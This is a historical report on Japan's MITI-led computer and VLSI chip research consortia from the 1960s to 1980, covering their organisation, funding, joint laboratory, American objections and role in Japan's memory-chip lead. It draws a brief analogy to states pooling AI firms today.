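# Japan's VLSI and Fifth Generation computer projects and how they were read abroad

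## MITI, the computer makers and IBM before 1976

In the 1970s and 1980s Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) brought competing Japanese computer makers together in a series of subsidised research projects. Three of them drew wide attention abroad: a project on very dense chips from 1976 to 1980, a 1980s project to build a very fast scientific computer, and the Fifth Generation project, begun in 1982 to build computers that draw logical inferences. Many observers in the United States and Europe expected Japan to dominate computing as a result, and several governments started programmes in response. Japanese firms came to lead the world in memory chips but did not dominate computing, and the Fifth Generation machines had no comparable success.

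The episode bears on the general question of what a foreign observer can conclude about a state's intentions and prospects when it pools its firms' researchers. People now ask the same question about governments that pool AI firms and computing power. In this report, a pooled effort is a project in which a state brings the researchers, money or equipment of several firms or laboratories into one programme. A decisive advantage is a lead so large that rivals could not recover from it or resist its holder. States pool effort for many reasons other than seeking such a lead, such as catching up with a foreign leader, keeping weak firms alive, or getting a budget past a finance ministry.

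An observer can mistake a plan to catch up for a plan to dominate, or expect a plan to succeed because it is large and orderly. An observer can also predict the result correctly but credit the pooled project with something the firms would have achieved anyway. This last mistake is easy to overlook because the forecast came true, but it matters because people apply the supposed cause to the next case.

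### What MITI could do for a computer maker

MITI existed from 1949 to 2001, when the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) replaced it. It was responsible for both foreign trade and most of Japanese manufacturing. This gave it a strong hold over firms in the 1950s and 1960s, because a company that wanted to license foreign technology had to get both the foreign currency and approval of the contract from MITI.

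The computer makers benefited from this in 1960. IBM, the American company that led the world market, needed MITI's permission for its Japanese subsidiary to send profits home freely, and the Japanese makers wanted IBM's patents. As Shimamoto recounts in *Unintended consequences of industrial policy* (2021), the two sides made a trade. From December 1960 the Japanese firms could use IBM's basic patents on identical terms, and IBM put off building computers in Japan for two years, so local production of its popular 1401 model began only in 1963. According to *Japanese computer manufacturers reach basic patent agreement with IBM*, a page in the online computer museum of the Information Processing Society of Japan, MITI accepted IBM's counterproposal in full. The ministry then did what it could to keep imported 1401s out, while public agencies and national universities gave priority to Japanese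 machines.

MITI's larger plan that year, proposed in October 1960, was to merge all the computer makers into one state-sponsored company. Part of the motive was budgetary. The Ministry of Finance did not want to fund several firms, and a single company would have given MITI a respectable case for the money. The plan failed because the makers refused to give up control of their production and sales. MITI then left production with the firms and moved joint development into subsidised projects.

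To support computer sales, MITI and seven makers set up the Japan Electronic Computer Company (JECC) in August 1961, with low-interest loans from a state bank. IBM rented out its machines, and Japanese makers could not afford to wait years for the rent, so JECC bought their computers and leased them to users. The makers still carried the commercial risk, because when a lease ended the maker had to take its machine back and pay JECC the remaining book value. In *Computers Inc*, a history of Japan's challenge to IBM, Anchordoguy gives JECC a key role and argues that by encouraging keen competition among domestic firms, the government avoided the sluggishness that protection tends to cause.

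### The research association

MITI's legal instrument for joint development was the research association (*kenkyū kumiai*), which let competing firms carry out a subsidised project together for a fixed term. Hashimoto's *Technological Research Associations and University-Industry Cooperation* traces the idea to Masao Sugimoto, the director of a MITI testing laboratory, who studied the research associations that Britain had created in 1917 and recommended something similar for Japan's smaller companies. A 1961 law established the form. Only companies could be members, although professors took part as consultants or subcontractors. Firms form an association for one research plan and dissolve it when they reach their goal, as 吉川 (2002) explains in *鉱工業技術研究組合 40 年の推移*, a review of the form's first forty years. Japanese firms set up 13 associations in the 1960s, 34 in the 1970s and 47 in the 1980s.

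Japan's joint research looked to Americans like government-approved collusion. Samuels (1987), in *Research Collaboration in Japan*, remarks that antimonopoly law had never prevented Japanese industrial policy from accommodating what firms wanted to do about foreign competition. But he also shows that more than nine in ten of the country's joint research projects ran under contracts between companies, outside the government consortia. Even in publicly funded projects, rivals very rarely worked in the same laboratory. They divided the tasks finely, and often two or more firms tried different routes to the same goal. Samuels compares the arrangement to a hive, with many participants working separately on a common product. Foreigners who counted research associations were therefore mostly counting projects in which firms divided up subsidised work, rather than projects in which they shared a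 laboratory.

The first computer project under the new law fits his description. In September 1962 NEC, Fujitsu and Oki Electric formed an association to build FONTAC, a large machine meant to rival IBM's 7040 and 7044, with up to 350 million yen in subsidies. They finished it in 1964 but never sold it. Each firm gained technology for its own products and a fair idea of what the other two were working with, which in Shimamoto's view made them compete harder afterwards.

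### Six makers in IBM's shadow

In 1964 IBM introduced System/360, a family of general-purpose computers ("mainframes") that could all run the same software. MITI responded in December 1966 with a five-year project to outperform it by 1971. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Launch of the large ultra-high-performance computer development project* (2023) puts the project's funding at 10 billion yen, of which 1.5 billion went to MITI's Electrotechnical Laboratory and 8.5 billion to Hitachi, NEC and a software company. IBM announced System/360's successor, System/370, in 1970, a year before MITI's deadline.

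Most of the Japanese makers relied on IBM's American competitors. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Brief History*, in the 1960s NEC worked with Honeywell, Hitachi with RCA, Toshiba with General Electric, Mitsubishi Electric with TRW and later SDS, and Oki with Sperry Rand. Of the six makers, only Fujitsu had no foreign partner. This dependence became awkward when Toshiba's partner, General Electric, left the computer business in 1970 and Hitachi's partner, RCA, followed in 1971.

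The makers did better at home than their technology would suggest. The domestic computer market grew from 50 billion yen in 1965 to 300 billion in 1970, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Establishment of the Ultra-High-Performance Electronic Computer Research Association*, and from 1968 Japanese machines outsold foreign ones in Japan by value and by number. It was unclear how much of that lead would survive without protection, which was about to end. Japan had joined the OECD, a group of rich market economies, and had become the second-largest capitalist economy, and the United States was pressing it to open its markets. In April 1971 the government decided to open the computer market by December 1975. It liberalised chip imports in 1974, and fully liberalised trade and investment in computers on 1 April 1976.

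### The three pairs of 1971

MITI responded to System/370 and the coming liberalisation by putting the six makers into three pairs: Fujitsu with Hitachi, NEC with Toshiba, and Mitsubishi Electric with Oki. It notified the firms in April 1971. All three pairs existed by November, and each pair formed a research association the following March.

Accounts differ on why MITI reorganised the computer makers into three pairs. Sakakibara (1983), in *From Imitation to Innovation*, an MIT working paper based partly on interviews with participants, writes that MITI forced the change on the makers to counter IBM. Shimamoto gives the central role to the Ministry of Finance, which was willing to fund the industry but again balked at paying several corporations, so MITI offered the three pairs as a compromise. Both accounts can be true, but if Shimamoto is right, some of what looked from abroad like strategic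 concentration was a way to make a budget request acceptable, and an observer who saw only the organisation chart could not tell how much.

Sources also seem to disagree on the size of the subsidy. Shimamoto writes that each group received about 57 billion yen through 1976, while the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Three Groups of Japanese Manufacturers* has the same figure in a sentence that reads most naturally as the total for all three. The figure is very probably the total. Shimamoto also reports an initial decision to spend 34.1 billion yen over three years, and spending at that rate for the five fiscal years from 1972 to 1976 comes to almost exactly 57 billion.

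The partners did not cooperate much. Sakakibara reports that they did not work closely together in production or sales, that there was considerable conflict within the pairs, above all between Hitachi and Fujitsu, and that the six firms stayed largely independent. The products support his account. Fujitsu and Hitachi brought out a common "M series" from 1974, but Fujitsu was responsible for the M-160 and M-190 and Hitachi for the M-170 and M-180. This division may have saved money, since neither firm had to design a whole range alone, but it required far less cooperation than merging two research staffs would have.

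All three pairs nonetheless delivered new series of computers on schedule, and the flood of foreign machines that some had feared after April 1976 did not come. Shimamoto counts this as an apparent success for policy, but it is hard to say which part of the policy was responsible for it. The makers had had fifteen years of protection, the rental company, subsidies, and competition with one another. Fujitsu also gained know-how by manufacturing a mainframe for Gene Amdahl, a former IBM designer, and came to own about 30 percent of his company. Amdahl insisted to TIME, in *Pacific Overtures*, that the technology was his. One American insurer bought the machine for $5.5 million, $1.3 million less than IBM's equivalent.

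### Chips, and the telephone company's part in them

By the mid-1970s, computer makers were competing largely on their chips. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries many transistors (tiny electrical switches) and the wiring between them. Manufacturers print the pattern onto the silicon in layers. Printing finer lines fits more transistors in the same space, which makes computers faster or cheaper. Very large scale integration (VLSI) means putting a very large number of transistors on one chip.

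Some chips compute ("logic") and others store data. The standard computer memory chip is the DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). It stores each bit, a one or a zero, as the presence or absence of electric charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks away, so the circuit has to rewrite it many times a second, which is why the memory is called "dynamic". A DRAM consists mostly of the same cell repeated, so engineers measure progress by the number of bits on a chip: 64K (65,536 bits), then 256K, then one megabit (a little over a million bits). Printing finer circuits improves both logic and memory, so research that a state funds to improve computers can also improve memory chips.

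Japanese firms already had 25 percent of the world semiconductor market in 1970, against 48 percent for American firms, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, although they specialised in parts for consumer electronics. Public bodies other than MITI also supported them.

Nippon Telegraph and Telephone (NTT), the state-owned telephone monopoly, answered to the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications rather than to MITI. The law forbade it to manufacture, so it did research in its own laboratories and bought equipment from a "family" of suppliers, chiefly NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi and Oki. The four had already joined NTT's laboratory in research on electronic telephone exchanges in 1956, according to Oki Electric's *High-Level Economic Growth, and Entrance into New Business Areas*. The CIA's *Nippon Telegraph and Telephone* (1984), a secret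 study that the agency released in 2010, describes how the system usually worked. NTT developed the basic technology in house and gave the firms test data and manufacturing know-how. Its engineers built and tested prototypes, most often with the suppliers, who then worked out commercial designs to NTT's specifications. Finally, NTT chose which firms would produce the item, let them use its patents, and bought from each in proportion to its contribution to the research.

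In computers this meant DIPS, a line of machines that NTT began to develop in 1967 with NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu for its data services. The CIA estimated its funding at nearly $600 million over the 1970s, almost a fifth of all Japanese computer research and development. MITI's 57 billion yen for the three pairs comes to about $235 million over five years at the rate Sakakibara uses, 243 yen to the dollar, which overstates the yen's value in the early 1970s. On these figures, NTT's spending on DIPS exceeded MITI's best-known computer subsidy both in total and per year.

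NTT started its own VLSI project in 1975, a year before MITI's, with NEC, Fujitsu and Hitachi taking part. The work ran until 1977 and covered the 64K memory chip, high-purity silicon and equipment for printing patterns with electron beams. A second project, on 256K memories, followed from 1978 to 1980. NTT and MITI planned their chip programmes separately and later agreed to exchange information. According to press reports cited by the CIA, MITI's project concentrated more on logic and NTT's more on memory, which would weaken the case for crediting MITI with Japan's later lead in DRAMs.

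The CIA judged that NTT's support had been worth more to the firms commercially than the research MITI sponsored. It admitted that the value was hard to quantify, and it may have overstated NTT's importance somewhat because it was writing during a dispute between Washington and Tokyo over NTT's purchasing. Its reasons are still plausible. NTT had strong laboratories, bought the resulting products, and did not make the firms share information. In the DIPS project, each maker even kept its own design.

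### The "Future System"

In 1975 a senior NTT employee visited IBM in the United States and came home believing he had seen a one-megabit chip, supposedly meant for IBM's next series of computers, code-named Future System. Such a chip would have held sixteen times as much as the 64K memory that NTT and its suppliers had only begun to develop. The news spread quickly, and Japanese industry expected the new machines in 1978, or 1980 at the latest, which would have put them on the Japanese market soon after it opened. Sakakibara reports that Tomisaburo Hashimoto, a leading politician of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, complained that Japan's computer industry was split among too many firms to stand up to "the monster, IBM".

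The IBM machine the Japanese had feared did not arrive. In January 1979 IBM announced the 4300 series, whose entry-level models had much better performance for their price than their predecessors, and in 1981 it extended the System/370 design. The Japanese, too, had misread a rival, based on a glimpse of a chip and a code name. The mistake helped them by giving engineers at five competing firms the same target and deadline, which Sakakibara lists among the reasons their joint project later went well.

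FONTAC was meant to match the IBM 7040 series, the 1966 project System/360, the pairs of 1971 System/370, and the chip project a machine that existed only in rumour. These targets suggest that the planners thought they were behind and might soon fall further behind. Nothing in the planning before 1976 points to a bid for a decisive advantage. That does not settle what they would do once they had caught up, and a foreign competitor facing a protected and subsidised industry might reasonably have taken little comfort from the difference. Five of the six makers, all but Oki, formed the VLSI association in March 1976, just as the last formal barriers to IBM were coming down.

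## The VLSI project, 1976 to 1980

The chip project that MITI and five computer makers started in March 1976 had a laboratory where engineers from all the competing firms worked side by side. Japan's earlier computer projects had no such laboratory. About forty research associations had MITI subsidies at the time, and according to Sakakibara none of the others had one either. The laboratory made the project famous, but only about a tenth of the project's staff worked there, and the firms did most of the rest of the work on their own premises.

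### Who wanted a joint laboratory

Accounts of the project's origin conflict. Sakakibara, relying on newspaper reports from 1975, writes that the idea of a joint laboratory came from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, not from MITI or the firms. The party's conditions were that the firms regroup from three pairs into two groups and do some of the work together on one site. All the firms objected at first because they wanted subsidies that left them free to pursue their own interests. MITI doubted that a large joint effort would work and expected the firms to resist it. The firms eventually gave way because they wanted the money.

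Other sources credit other people. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project* names Shoji Tanaka, a University of Tokyo professor who called for a national effort in a report of December 1974. The National Academies' *"Hybrid" Organizations*, an American study of Japanese research, mentions conflicting views at the time and attributes the concept to a MITI division and the leaders of the ministry's Electrotechnical Laboratory (ETL). The most detailed account is *超LSI国家プロジェクト*, a 1997 study by 谷, a former Mitsubishi Electric employee who drew on the association's own anniversary history. It gives the central role to Okabe, a MITI official who began planning in the spring of 1975. He wanted one association with its own laboratory for three reasons. The firms were working with lines three to five micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide,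 and a one-megabit chip needed lines narrower than one micrometre. The cost might reach 100 billion yen. Japan would also need the chips by 1979 to answer the rumoured IBM machine in time.

These versions are compatible if the party applied the pressure and MITI's staff decided what form the project would take. In that case, the scepticism Sakakibara describes would have been limited to part of the ministry. The anniversary history also warrants some caution, because the association published it in 1990, when the founders had every reason to claim credit for a project they regarded as a success.

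MITI's first plan left out both Mitsubishi Electric and Oki. 谷 reports that Mitsubishi Electric's president went to the ministry day after day to ask for a place, which the company got. Oki resisted less and remained excluded. It was in serious financial difficulty and had given up developing its own large computers, and its president said that exclusion could not be helped if the chips were meant for large machines.

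The firms and MITI then argued over the laboratory's size and aim. The firms wanted it as small as possible and confined to basic research, with most of the work done in their own laboratories. MITI wanted it large, because it had to justify spending so much public money. The firms also wanted to aim at memory chips of 64K to 128K, which they expected to sell soon. MITI wanted one or two megabits, arguing that the state should pay for riskier work that would produce results in five to ten years. 谷 thinks the result came close to what MITI wanted. That is right about the target, but the staff figures suggest that the firms largely got their way on size.

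The Ministry of Finance also disliked paying for chip research twice, once through MITI and once through NTT. In July 1975 the MITI minister asked NTT's president to avoid duplication, and the president agreed in principle. The two efforts stayed separate, however, and NTT continued its own chip work. That September, the finance official who examined MITI's budget worried that the project might one day set off a trade dispute with the United States.

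Choosing a site took about half a year. Toshiba and Fujitsu proposed places, and NEC offered an empty floor of about 3,000 square metres in its new central research laboratory in Kawasaki. Newspapers reported in early October 1975 that NEC's offer had won. Later that month some participants objected that the site was not neutral and suggested a cable-television company's building in Tokyo, and in January 1976 a trade paper was still reporting that the laboratory might go to NTT. The researchers moved into NEC's laboratory in August 1976, five months after the association's founding, but did not have a working clean room (a dust-free workshop for making chips) until December.

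### Five firms, three laboratories

The association's seven legal members were the five makers and the two companies that ran the group laboratories. Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric set up Computer Development Laboratories (CDL) in December 1975. NEC and Toshiba used NEC-Toshiba Information Systems (NTIS), which they already owned.

The firms governed the association through layers of committees. Their presidents formed the board, which met two or three times a year and decided little. Its chairmanship alternated between the two groups. A general committee of vice-presidents and managing directors met monthly and made the final decisions. Below it, department managers sat on an administrative committee and on a technical committee that chose research topics and assigned people and money to them.

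Two men from MITI's side ran the project day to day. The managing director, Masato Nebashi, was a retired MITI official with long experience of national projects. Yasuo Tarui, a semiconductor researcher on loan from ETL, directed the joint laboratory. He later gave his own account in *超ＬＳＩ共同研究所の思い出とその後の歩み* (垂井 2020), a memoir for the laboratory's former staff. Tarui remained on the civil-service pay scale, but the member companies paid his salary. A few days after work began, a member of the technical committee visited him and said little except that he would no longer treat Tarui as an official. Tarui wrote the memoir some forty years later and admits that it dwells on his difficulties, but the story fits the committee structure, in which the firms controlled the decisions that mattered to them.

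The division of work between the laboratories was the most delicate of these decisions. From October 1975 Tarui chaired a MITI subcommittee that had to find research topics for the joint laboratory. The more advanced firms feared that their know-how would leak to the others, so their managers proposed activities that involved no research, such as buying expensive foreign equipment and meeting now and then to assess it. Tarui proposed instead to restrict the laboratory to work that was "basic and common", so that the firms would have less need to share their existing know-how and each would have some use for the results.

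Silicon crystals suited this rule well. All five firms bought their wafers (the thin silicon discs on which chips are made) from outside suppliers, so none had a crystal department to protect. The joint laboratory did all the research on crystals and on printing fine patterns, but only the basic research on processing, testing and devices. The group laboratories did the applied work in those three areas and all the chip design, which Tarui kept out of the joint laboratory because it was too close to the products. A manufacturer later thanked him for that. *Government Programs on Advanced Technology and Manufacturing Techniques* (Bullis, 1978), a talk by an official of the US National Bureau of Standards, adds that each firm separately developed the circuits and hardware for its own computers.

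### How much was joint

The staff figures in 谷 show where most of the work took place.

| Laboratory | Who took part | Staff in the first year | Staff at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory | All five firms and ETL | 54 | 100 |
| CDL | Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric | 65 | 400 |
| NTIS | NEC, Toshiba | 186 | 370 |

The joint laboratory had 18 percent of the staff in the first year and between 11 and 12 percent at the end. Estimates of its share of the money cover about the same range. Bullis expected it to absorb about a fifth of the project's resources. According to Tarui's memoir, it had a little over a tenth of the association's budget. Tarui had a reason to give a low figure, because he was arguing that the laboratory was too small a part of the project to need secrecy. But he was making the argument to Nebashi, who knew the budget, so his figure is probably the better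 one.

The joint laboratory's share of the project's 70 billion yen was a tenth to a fifth, or 7 to 14 billion. The state contributed about 30 billion, so even if public money had paid for the whole laboratory, more than half of the state's contribution would have gone to work outside it.

The group laboratories were joint only in a weaker sense. Sakakibara describes them as scattered among the companies, with little exchange of information between sites. One of CDL's research departments was inside Mitsubishi Electric's own chip laboratory. CDL and NTIS continued with further development work until 1986, six years after the joint laboratory closed. Roughly one researcher in nine worked under the arrangement a foreigner might have pictured, with the five companies' chip research merged under MITI.

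### Subsidy or loan

The project spent about 70 billion yen ($288 million) over four years. Sources disagree about how much of this the state provided and in what form.

Sakakibara puts the state's share at 30 billion yen, or 43 percent, and the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan puts it at 29 billion. Bullis and a 2011 slide from Japan's Cabinet Office, *日本の産学官連携の成功事例（超LSI技術研究組合）*, both give about 40 percent. Only the National Academies give 60 percent, which is very likely the companies' share mislabeled as the state's. MITI had asked for 35 billion yen and received about 30 billion. 谷 reports that each of the five firms paid about 8 billion, which comes to about 40 billion, or 57 percent of the total.

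The museum calls the money a subsidy, while Sakakibara calls it "repayable interest-free loans". According to the National Academies, the companies had to repay the government when they turned a profit on the technologies, which reconciles the two descriptions. The money was a conditional subsidy because, unlike an ordinary lender, the state bore the risk that the research would fail. None of these sources shows how much the firms repaid, so the final cost to the state is uncertain, but it was at most about 30 billion yen plus the lost interest.

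The state gave companies tax relief in addition to its direct payment. Hane (1990), in *Government-Promoted Collective Research and Development in Japan*, a report for the US Department of Energy, describes the rules for research associations in general. Companies could deduct everything they spent on running an association and buying its equipment, and could write off three-quarters of the cost of experimental facilities within three years.

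The budget was not enormous by American standards. It averaged 17.5 billion yen ($72 million) a year, of which the state paid about 7.5 billion. Mark Shepherd, the head of Texas Instruments, remarked that his company could and did spend that much on its own. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, was reportedly committing 1,500 people and $117 million to VLSI, though Sakakibara does not give the period. According to 谷, IBM's whole research budget in 1974 was about 300 billion yen, seventeen times the VLSI project's yearly average. That figure covers all of IBM's research, so it is a better indication of IBM's reserves than of its spending on chips. Fujitsu, the largest Japanese computer maker, spent 25 billion yen on research that year.

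Sakakibara writes that the project's annual budget was two or three times what the five Japanese firms could potentially have spent on semiconductor research in a year. That would put their potential spending at roughly 6 to 9 billion yen, yet their own contribution to the project averaged 10 billion yen a year. Unless the estimate is too low, the firms spent more than they otherwise would have, rather than simply replacing their own spending with the government's.

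Events at Mitsubishi Electric support this reading. Nearly all its directors had made their careers in heavy electrical equipment, and they hesitated to buy chip-making machines they did not understand. A head-office committee normally had to approve any machine costing more than ten million yen. 谷, who joined the company's chip laboratory in 1983, heard from colleagues that during the project junior managers in their twenties could approve machines costing over a hundred million. The project had its own budget and MITI's support, and rival companies were buying the same equipment. His informants thought the company would not have bought it otherwise. They had benefited from the money, and he questioned people from only one firm, which was not the strongest. Still, their explanation is plausible, and the project could have increased investment in this way even if the joint laboratory had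 invented nothing.

Much of this equipment was American. Sakakibara cites an estimate that a quarter to a third of the project's funding went to the United States for advanced manufacturing and test equipment. That is 17.5 to 23 billion yen, more than half as much as the state contributed. The project was also trying to replace the American machines it was buying.

### Drawing circuits with electrons

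Three of the joint laboratory's six teams worked on lithography, the printing of circuit patterns. The manufacturer coats a wafer with a light-sensitive layer and shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern as a photographic negative does. Lines narrower than about a micrometre are hard to print with ordinary ultraviolet light because its waves are too long.

A beam of electrons can draw much finer lines than light can. In electron-beam lithography, a computer steers the beam over a sensitive surface and draws the pattern without a mask. This is slower than printing with light, because the beam draws the pattern piece by piece while light prints it all at once. Manufacturers who want large numbers of chips therefore use the beam mainly to make masks and print the wafers with light. For the finest work, they draw the mask at about ten times the final size. A stepper then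 shrinks the image through a lens, prints it on one small area of the wafer, moves the wafer along and prints it again. The main machines needed for the megabit generation were therefore an electron-beam writer for the masks and a stepper for the wafers.

The laboratory planned to build its electron-beam writers twice within the four years. Teams led by engineers from Hitachi, Fujitsu and Toshiba each designed a first machine independently. They were free to try bold ideas, and they discussed the merits and faults of all three designs as they worked. They then used what they learned to build a second machine with the performance they needed. The first round took two years, which Tarui thought was barely enough. By March 1980 the project had three kinds of electron-beam system that could draw lines of one micrometre or less at high speed. The Fujitsu-led team's version used a rectangular beam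 of adjustable size, which covers a shape in fewer exposures than a fine point does.

The crystal team studied warping and the tiny defects that form in silicon wafers when chip-making heats them repeatedly. The researchers traced the defects to carbon and oxygen in the crystal. They found that wafers warped because the oxygen was unevenly distributed or because parts of the wafer expanded by different amounts in the heat, and they worked out countermeasures. The other teams built equipment for etching circuits with gas instead of liquid chemicals and a device that located faults by scanning a chip with a laser. They also studied how to lay out the smallest possible memory cell.

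Days after the laboratory closed, Tarui told a newspaper that Japan had caught up with IBM in semiconductor technology and had passed it in narrow fields such as electron-beam lithography. Tarui was not a neutral judge, and the later history of the equipment is better evidence. Foreign machines, mostly American, had 70 to 80 percent of the Japanese market for chip-making equipment in the project's first years and about 50 percent in 1980, according to a study for the US Congress that Sakakibara cites. 谷 reproduces a ranking of the world's ten largest equipment makers, in which Japanese firms held one place in 1980 and five in 1990. He credits the project with Japan's dominance in steppers. That is probably too much credit, since equipment makers also benefit when their domestic customers grow, and those customers grew very fast in the 1980s. The mask writer is easier to trace to the project.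 By Tarui's account, it passed from the laboratory through Toshiba Machine to NuFlare, which had 70 to 80 percent of the world market in 2019.

There is also good reason to expect that pooling helped with equipment in particular. A maker of chip machines needs advice from its customers. Usually it gets this from one chip company, which then does not want rivals to buy the machine because its secrets are built into it. Chip makers also tended to describe their needs vaguely to protect their secrets. About fifty outside companies, including Canon and Olympus, made experimental machines and materials with the joint laboratory. The project paid for the prototypes, five customers had agreed on what they wanted, and the supplier could afterwards sell the result to anyone, including foreigners. One supplier recalled that the orders had for once been clear.

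The joint laboratory worked on the tools and the silicon, not on memory chips. Tarui's memoir makes clear that the fabrication technology for the megabit DRAM, the target that had prompted the project, came from the firms' own laboratories.

The association filed more than a thousand patent applications. Researchers in the joint laboratory accounted for about half of them, though they were only a ninth of the staff. One possible reason is that the firms preferred to keep applied results secret or to patent them separately. Of the applications, 58 percent named a single applicant, 25 percent came from several people at one firm, and 16 percent came from people at different firms. Sakakibara presents this split as the association's, but he took it from an article by Tarui about the joint laboratory, so it may describe only the laboratory's half. In that case about 80 inventions involved people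 from different firms, and otherwise about 160 did. Tarui thought that 16 percent might look low but showed significant interaction. He had a point, because patents leave out colleagues who helped informally, but most of the recorded inventions still came from one person or one firm.

Some critics said that the laboratory had produced little that was original, and Tarui did not really dispute it. He had 50 people only after a year and 100 only after two, and a fundamentally new idea needs five to ten years before anyone can prove it. The laboratory therefore collected ideas that the firms already had and tested them systematically. Sakakibara explains the timing similarly, saying that by the mid-1970s many proposals for making VLSI chips existed and the remaining work was to evaluate them, which suits a group better than an individual. This is a little at odds with the title of his study,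 *From Imitation to Innovation*, and with his view of the project as a turning point towards creative technology. On his evidence, the project was very good engineering aimed at catching up.

### Engineers on loan from competitors

Firms that have to lend staff to a joint project tend to send people they can spare. The four-year limit made it easier to lend good engineers, because companies knew when they would get them back. Tarui also took part in the selection. He began with about twenty people he knew personally, and according to Sakakibara he drew up a list of names by academic performance and asked the companies for them. Tarui's own memoir gives the team leaders a larger part in recruiting from their firms. Toshiba sent the head of its integrated-circuit research laboratory. The National Academies, however, report that the short-term aim of catching up with IBM made it hard to attract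 the best researchers. Sakakibara and Tarui's other admirers relied heavily on participants, who were unlikely to rate themselves poorly, so it remains unclear whether the project got the firms' best people.

Every company wanted to lead a lithography team, but there were only three. Tarui gave them to Hitachi, Fujitsu and Toshiba because of their experience with electron-beam machines. Mitsubishi Electric led the processing team, NEC the testing and devices team, and ETL the crystal team. Every team included people from more than one firm. The crystal team was thoroughly mixed, but in each lithography team the leader's own company had a majority, so that the team could draw on that company's skills when it built large machines there. To compensate, Tarui put two people each from Mitsubishi Electric and NEC into all three lithography teams, so that those firms would learn everything the teams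 found out.

He and Nebashi also gave the researchers reasons to talk across teams. They deliberately chose some problems that concerned everyone. Warped wafers, for instance, were a crystal problem, but they affected the design of the lithography machines, the heat treatment and the devices too. Once or twice a month about forty people met to discuss recent results, which also circulated in internal reports. On Saturdays all the research rooms were open to everybody.

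Much of this cooperation began as open quarrelling. The firms took about a year to agree on research topics, and Nebashi recalled that they made no effort to hide their hostility or their selfish aims. Disputes over schedules, budgets and large machines followed. The subsidy rules unexpectedly helped, because the association had to submit a detailed application each year and could not change it afterwards. The researchers therefore had to agree in writing on who would do what.

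The parent companies continued to evaluate their own researchers. The association reported working hours and the team leaders' opinions to them, but had no evaluation or bonus scheme itself. Nebashi thought that researchers who felt cut off from their companies would be more anxious and cooperate less, and Sakakibara agrees that the arrangement let them speak more freely. This is a reasonable guess, but neither had a comparison case to test it against.

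Nebashi's best-known method was to drink with the staff. NEC forbade alcohol in its laboratory, so he turned his office into a bar, and one participant called this "management by whisky". He listened to complaints there, tried to remove their causes, and repeatedly told the researchers that the project was unique in the world. Sakakibara describes Nebashi and Tarui as complementary leaders who each kept to his own area. But Tarui, who did not drink and seldom joined them, wrote in his memoir that he found it a strain that his subordinates spent so many evenings with his superior.

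Know-how leaked between the firms despite the rule about basic research. A former participant told a television interviewer that an engineer from one company would casually mention the solution to a problem that had been troubling another, whose engineer quietly took note. This happened daily and brought the firms closer to the same level. The firms also learned what their rivals were working on, which helped research managers persuade their own directors. The weaker firms must have gained most from this, and the Mitsubishi Electric people 谷 questioned all called the project a success.

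When the laboratory closed in March 1980, the firms divided the equipment without a dispute and all the researchers went back to their employers. Nebashi became an executive at IBM's Japanese subsidiary.

### The American complaint and the patents

By late 1977 American chip makers were publicly attacking the project. In November the president of Fairchild, one of the oldest of these companies, called the project an antitrust offence and said it forced American companies to compete against Japan as if it were a single corporation. Others called the subsidies a hidden trade barrier and complained that outsiders could not use the association's patents.

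The association's secrecy made matters worse. It preferred press announcements to scientific papers, probably because it had to show taxpayers some results. It made sixteen announcements to the Japanese press in four years. American engineers who heard of a new electron-beam machine in this way could not question its designers. In 1977 the organisers of the International Electron Devices Meeting in Washington, a leading conference, invited Tarui to describe the laboratory. He pleaded with Nebashi for permission, arguing that the laboratory's work was basic and its budget small, but the association refused. On 5 December he spoke instead to perhaps six hundred people about research that Japanese scientists had already published, though he could promise that the laboratory would publish its scientific results. The next day a vice-president of National Semiconductor denounced the subsidies in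 a speech in California and urged his listeners not to buy Japanese products.

Tarui later thought that giving an open account, or walking a few American reporters down the laboratory's narrow corridor, would have calmed people. It might have, but it would not have answered the objection to the subsidies. Sources differ on how closed the laboratory was. Tarui writes that the committee allowed no outside visits until the end, but Sakakibara lists visitors from IBM, Texas Instruments, Motorola, Siemens, Philips and the French and German governments, and says IBM came three times. Perhaps most of them came late, or met the managers without seeing the machines.

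The complaint about subsidies was weaker than it sounded. Bullis cites an estimate by the American chip makers' own association that the US government had supported nearly 30 percent of the country's semiconductor research and development between 1958 and 1976. Missile and space programmes had also been the first market for integrated circuits. The Japanese state paid a larger share of the VLSI project, about 43 percent, but that was one project, not a whole industry's research. The Americans could fairly reply that their government's direct support had since fallen by more than half. They could add that this support had mostly paid for basic research or particular devices, whereas MITI was paying for manufacturing methods that commercial firms could use at once.

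The critics had a more specific case on the patents, and MITI gave way. In January 1980, two months before the joint laboratory closed, it announced that American companies could license all the project's patents. According to 谷, the privately owned patents were already open, and the association now added those owned by the state or jointly by the state and the firms. This met the Americans' demand as they had put it. It had less practical value, because a company with a licence may use an invention but still has to learn how to run the process. Bullis had made a similar point in 1978, when the Japanese said they would publish their advances. He said that those who did the work would still have the advantage. Foreign chip makers could buy some of that experience built into Japanese machines once these came on the market, but the rest stayed with the engineers, who had returned to their companies.

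## Japan's lead in memory chips and the consortium's part in it

By 1981, a year after the joint laboratory closed, Japanese firms had overtaken American firms in 64K DRAMs, then the newest memory chip. By 1986 they led the world in total semiconductor sales. The foreign observers who had expected Japan to take much of the chip market were right, and many of them credited the VLSI project. The project's contribution is much harder to establish than the lead itself, because the same firms were also working with NTT, investing heavily, controlling quality well and supplying a fast-growing home market. Any of these could have produced much of the lead.

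### How large the lead was

Japanese firms entered the DRAM business almost as soon as it existed. NEC developed a 1K chip in 1971, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Decade of LSIs*, after the American company Intel had introduced the product. Japanese firms stayed behind for three generations, until one became the first to produce the 64K chip commercially, according to Chuma and Hashimoto's *Moore's Law, Increasing Complexity, and the Limits of Organization* (2008).

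| Memory chip | First commercial production | Position of Japanese firms |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 1975, Texas Instruments | Behind American firms |
| 16K | 1977, Mostek (American) | Behind, but exporting more to the United States from 1977 |
| 64K | 1980, Hitachi | Ahead of American firms from 1981 |
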